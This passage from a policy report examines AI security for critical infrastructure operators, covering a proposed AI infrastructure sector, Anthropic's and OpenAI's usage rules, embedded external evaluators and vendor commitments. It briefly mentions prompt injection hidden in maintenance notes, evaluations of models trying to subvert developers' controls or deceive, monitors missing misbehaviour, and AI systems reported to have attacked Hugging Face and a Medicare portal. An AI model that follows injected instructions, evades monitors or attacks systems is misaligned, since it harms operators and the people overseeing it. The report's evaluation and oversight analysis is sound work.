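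Federal agencies must already use the catalogue for their own systems, so an agency could adopt an overlay without a new law and require its AI suppliers to meet it. A grid operator could copy the overlay into a contract. A contract should name a final version, because NIST may revise a draft after public comment.

### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water and information technology, but not AI. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI, with CISA as the lead agency. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), the proposed sector would include organisations and facilities whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI. It would range from model weights to data centres and specialised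 chips.

Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue in their proposal that many services depend on a handful of models, so one attack could spread across several sectors. If 300 utilities used maintenance software built on the same model, someone who tampered with that model could affect them all. No single utility would see the pattern, but a lead agency could. There have also been physical attacks, with Iranian drones striking Amazon data centres.

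A designation would give AI companies access to federal help, often free, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence. Maksimov prefers CISA because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that span more than one.

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, agrees that the government will one day treat the most advanced models as critical infrastructure, but thinks it could do so within an existing sector such as information technology. He notes that the space and cloud industries have asked for their own sectors, and he expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead on AI security. The Treasury and the Commerce Department have become more prominent in AI policy under Trump, and the task force is now another contender for that role.

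A bigger objection is that the help would go to the wrong companies. The largest AI developers can afford excellent security teams. Many infrastructure operators can't, and days after the proposal appeared, CISA ended its free assessments for them. Unless Congress funded the new sector separately, CISA would have to take time away from operators such as water utilities to help AI companies.

Designation also creates few duties and does not guarantee the services that come with it. In January 2017 the government designated election systems as critical infrastructure, which gave state officials access to free federal help without putting them under federal control. In early 2025 CISA stopped funding the centre that shared threat information with election offices, although the designation remained in place.

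There is still a reasonable case for a narrower arrangement. The government could treat the few AI models that many operators depend on as part of the information technology sector, and offer their developers threat intelligence on condition that they promptly warn operators when a model is faulty or compromised. The developers would get intelligence they can't buy, and utilities would get warnings that neither the accord nor their own contracts now guarantee.

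## What AI providers and equipment vendors have changed

No US law requires a supplier to warn a utility about a faulty model, so American utilities depend heavily on their suppliers' voluntary commitments. Over the past year, Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their rules for customers who use AI in high-stakes work, and both have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These changes give operators little of what CISA and its partners told them in December 2025 to demand, and the companies seem to have made them mostly for other reasons.

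### What customers may do with a model

An AI company's usage policy sets conditions for everyone who uses its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, covers businesses that build products on its model Claude and the people who use those products. If the pump software in the earlier example ran on Claude, the water utility's planners would have to follow Anthropic's rules even though the utility has no contract with Anthropic.

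Both companies forbid attacks on infrastructure. Anthropic bans any use that helps to disrupt power grids, water treatment, medical devices, telecommunications, emergency services or transport. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has a broader ban on damaging or breaking into someone else's system or property. These bans give the companies grounds to close an attacker's account, but they have to detect the attack first.

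The rules for legitimate users differ more. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has prohibited "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Those areas include critical infrastructure and product safety components. An action is high-stakes if, for example, it materially affects someone's safety or access to essential services. In OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the ban covered only high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and "other steps". This suits agents better, because an agent can do harm through a series of small steps that nobody would call a decision.

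Anthropic has a separate rule for equipment that can take "High-risk Physical Actions". A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on pressure, temperature, dose and the like must come from the equipment itself or from "a controller independent of model output". The mention of pressure and dose suggests that the rule could cover pumps and chemical dosing lines.

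If a language model changed a pump's speed once a minute and a person spent 30 seconds reviewing each change, the reviews would take 12 hours a day. Under OpenAI's rule, the utility would have to argue that the changes aren't high-stakes, perhaps because an ordinary controller keeps the tank within limits, or that approving a range of speeds in advance counts as review. OpenAI doesn't say whether such approval counts. Anthropic's rule is easier to apply to a pump, since an engineer can set the limits once and test the stop button. With a float switch or a conventional controller backing up the AI, the rule is also close to what CISA and its partners recommend.

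Anthropic has also changed direction with its rule on equipment. It said in an earlier update that its requirements for high-risk uses applied only when a model's output reached consumers, not in dealings between businesses, so they would probably not have covered a utility that bought control software from a vendor. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude to control equipment of this kind.

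Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the customer responsible for safe use. Under Anthropic's rules on high-risk advice and decisions, the qualified person who reviews the output "remains responsible" for its accuracy and appropriateness. OpenAI tells customers that its rules do not replace their legal requirements or professional duties. It is less reasonable to hold customers responsible for a defect in the model than for their own choices, and a usage policy gives them no way to find out about the defect.

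AI companies' enforcement of their usage rules could itself disrupt a plant. Anthropic can limit, suspend or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation, and OpenAI can withhold access to protect its service or other people. If an equipment vendor serves 300 utilities through one account, misuse by one utility could in principle cut off the other 299. An operator should therefore ask its vendor what would happen to the product if the AI company suspended the vendor's account.

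The policies may also hinder tests that the agencies recommend. The May 2026 guidance tells operators to check whether an agent can bypass its safeguards. But Anthropic requires prior authorisation for attempts to bypass its safeguards by jailbreaking or prompt injection, and OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing". A utility that wants to test its own assistant by hiding an instruction in a maintenance note would be wise to get written permission first, probably through the vendor.

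### The policies against the six demands

The six demands are addressed to OT vendors, but a vendor can pass on only what its AI supplier provides. The table shows how far the two AI companies' public rules and products would help a vendor meet each demand.

| Demand | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Details of AI features | Partly met: people who receive high-risk advice "must be clearly told" that AI produced it | Partly met: "We publish what our systems can and can't do" |
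| Components and model supply chain | Not met by the disclosure rule: users "do not need to identify Anthropic, Claude, or the model used" | Not stated in the usage policy |
| Notice of improper advice | Not stated in the usage policy, though customers can report bad outputs to Anthropic | Partly met: general publications, with no promise to warn a particular customer |
| Limits on data use | Partly met: business terms have barred training on customers' data | Partly met: no training on business data by default |
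| Operation without constant internet access | Not met for Claude itself, but high-risk equipment must reach a safe state if the connection fails | Partly met: customers can run the open-weight gpt-oss models on site, but not the strongest models |
| An off switch for AI features | Partly met: a person must be able to stop high-risk equipment "at any time", but the customer has to provide the switch | Not stated in the usage policy, which requires human review |

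"Not stated" is weak evidence that a provider has made no promise, because a usage policy mainly sets rules for customers. Providers usually put their promises to customers in commercial contracts, and large customers can negotiate private terms. An equipment maker that spends millions of dollars a year on a model may well have a clause about faulty outputs that its competitors and its own customers have never seen.

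Anthropic gives users an email address and a button for reporting outputs that seem inaccurate or harmful. But if a utility in Ohio reports that the model recommends the wrong valve, Anthropic's usage policy doesn't commit it to telling a utility in Texas that uses the same model. CISA and its partners want the Texas utility to get a warning even before anyone has proved the fault.

Anthropic's disclosure rule also falls short of what the agencies want. It protects the person who gets the advice, who may not care which company trained the model. But a plant engineer needs the model's name to look up its known weaknesses. The rule doesn't stop vendors from naming the model, so a utility can still require this by contract.

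Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict using their models' outputs to train other models, which is one way to make a product work offline. An equipment vendor might use a large cloud model to label 10,000 maintenance notes, then train a small model on the results and install it at the plant. Anthropic requires authorisation before a customer uses Claude's outputs to train any AI model. OpenAI's narrower ban covers models intended as substitutes for its own models or services. OpenAI might therefore allow a small classifier that sorts maintenance notes but not a plant assistant that replaced a subscription to its service.

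### Siemens and Rockwell

Two of the largest makers of plant controllers, Siemens and Rockwell Automation, met parts of the demands before the agencies made them. In 2023, both announced assistants that help engineers write controller code and said the assistants used OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. A buyer could therefore learn whose technology was in the product and roughly where it ran, which is part of the second demand, but would also need to know the exact version of the model.

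Rockwell had also developed a module that sits in the same rack as the controller and learns to predict a process from the controller's own data. The readings don't need to go to a cloud, so the module meets the demand for operation without constant internet access, unlike the assistants that run on Azure. Because products from the same vendor can differ in this way, an operator should ask about each one separately.

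Siemens and several of its competitors publish security advisories every month, but these would not normally warn of model drift. To check the terms on drift, data use and the off switch, an operator needs the contract and manual for the particular product, not announcements or brochures. A vendor may agree to such terms without saying so publicly.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI companies have changed more in how they let outsiders examine them. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* set out contract terms requiring outside testers to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. The company said it checked for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but testers who disagreed with its review still could not publish without approval.

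The agreements of autumn 2026 give outsiders more freedom. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

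A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the conditions.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to employees' | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in preset categories such as customer data and model architecture | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
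| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour |

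When AI companies can redact outside assessments, readers may lose much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a broader power than the preset categories in the table allow, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of the redacted evidence.

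OpenAI's arrangement has drawn more criticism because in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Talking to staff matters because it can reveal documents that evaluators wouldn't otherwise know to request. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

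In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He also quotes a condition that Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Payment is another possible weakness. Anthropic is also bringing in the consulting firm Accenture, and said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from Anthropic alone, 20 times the annual budget of the NIST centre that tests advanced models. An evaluator that depends on such a customer has a reason to avoid upsetting it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent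 evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

### How far the evaluators' work reaches infrastructure

These evaluations would help a water company mainly if they prevented another intrusion like the one at the Medicare portal, and some of the work is relevant to that. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest current training run of one kind, including failures that its own monitors missed. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on a further test of the monitors. Better monitors might have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach.

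OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", but an operator mostly needs to know how a model behaves after an equipment vendor has built it into a product. None of the evaluators in the table has been asked to check whether a maintenance assistant gives sound advice about pumps, or whether a vendor has connected it safely. An evaluator inside the AI company couldn't check the connection, because it is at the plant.

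Accenture might come closer to answering the first question. Its job includes testing Claude and Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic expects it to draw on its experience of how businesses in many industries use AI. It could, for example, test Claude on control-room tasks that include wrong sensor readings and emails with hidden instructions, though Anthropic didn't promise such a test in its announcement.

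The limits on publication could also matter to operators. If an agent running on an internal-only model broke into a utility, Transluce could not publish its findings about that model. Its complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could press the company to act, but the utility would still depend on OpenAI for a warning.

### The Secure by Design pledge

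CISA had tried voluntary commitments with software companies before. In May 2024, 68 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, signed its Secure by Design pledge, and the number passed 250 within a year. They promised a good-faith effort to show measurable progress within a year of signing on seven goals:

- more use of multi-factor authentication
- fewer default passwords
- fewer vulnerabilities of at least one common type
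- more customers installing security patches
- a public policy for reporting vulnerabilities
- complete and timely public records of vulnerabilities
- better means for customers to find evidence of intrusions

The pledge was more specific than the AI companies' accord with the White House, but each signatory chose how to measure its own progress. For example, Amazon Web Services reported that more than 750,000 of its most powerful customer accounts had turned on multi-factor authentication between April and October 2024. This improved security, but to compare it with a rival's progress, a buyer would also need to know how many such accounts still lacked the protection.

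It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from the pledge. Amazon had announced in October 2023, seven months before signing, that it would start requiring multi-factor authentication for these accounts in 2024. The pledge may have sped up the work or led the company to publish the figure. Signing also did not make a company's products safe. Ivanti, another early signatory, had to fix a new flaw in its remote access software in January 2025, after attackers had begun to exploit it.

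The pledge's main limit for infrastructure was that it covered business software and cloud services but made physical products optional. A maker of pump controllers could sign for its office software and leave the controllers unchanged. The two officials who had led the campaign left CISA in April 2025, so the agency had less capacity to press companies about their results.

A similar pledge for AI in OT would work better with a common measure, such as the share of a vendor's AI products for which it names the model and its version. Utilities could then compare vendors on that figure.

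### Guidance, law or incidents?

Companies most clearly credit an agency in their progress reports on the Secure by Design pledge, which they published at CISA's request. The dates and wording of the other changes suggest that something other than an agency prompted them.

OpenAI's list of sensitive areas already included critical infrastructure in October 2025, more than a month before CISA and its partners published their principles. The list closely resembles the high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, including education, employment, migration and law enforcement. OpenAI also bans inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Act has almost the same ban with the same exception. European law is therefore a more convincing explanation for the list than American guidance. OpenAI describes its October 2026 revision as a clarification of its requirements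 for high-stakes uses. The company had disclosed several incidents by then, but does not give them as the reason for the revision.

Anthropic's rule on equipment is the most likely example of the December 2025 principles' influence, because the two are so similar. But independent limits and emergency stops were standard in machinery long before language models. Anthropic mentions machinery, vehicle, aviation, medical device and workplace safety law alongside the rule, so the rule may be based on those laws instead.

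Incidents and commercial rivalry probably explain most of the agreements with evaluators. NPR reports that Altman made his promise after details emerged of how OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face, and after Anthropic had announced a similar programme. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) traces the idea to a call by AI company leaders in September to pace the development of the most advanced models. Altman's promise came on 12 September, 17 days before the White House accord. NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended external evaluators on 16 October, a day after Anthropic announced METR's access. Both companies have linked their programmes to the accord, so it may have helped turn the promises into contracts, but the agencies' October recommendation came too late to have prompted them.

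### Are buyers asking?

Customers could still push suppliers to follow the guidance by refusing products that don't meet it. The available surveys cover businesses in general, so they are only a rough guide to power and water companies. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, 37% of respondents said their organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, compared with 64% in the 2026 edition. Having a process doesn't mean that suppliers answered their customers' questions, or that customers rejected any products because of the answers.

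Companies seem to check their suppliers' suppliers less often than their direct suppliers. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025, 14% of businesses said they reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 7% did so for their wider supply chain. Most of those businesses were small and had nothing to do with infrastructure, and the question was about security in general. If water companies behaved similarly, only about one in seven would review the risks from the vendor of their pump software, and about one in fourteen would review those from the firm that trained the AI model in it.
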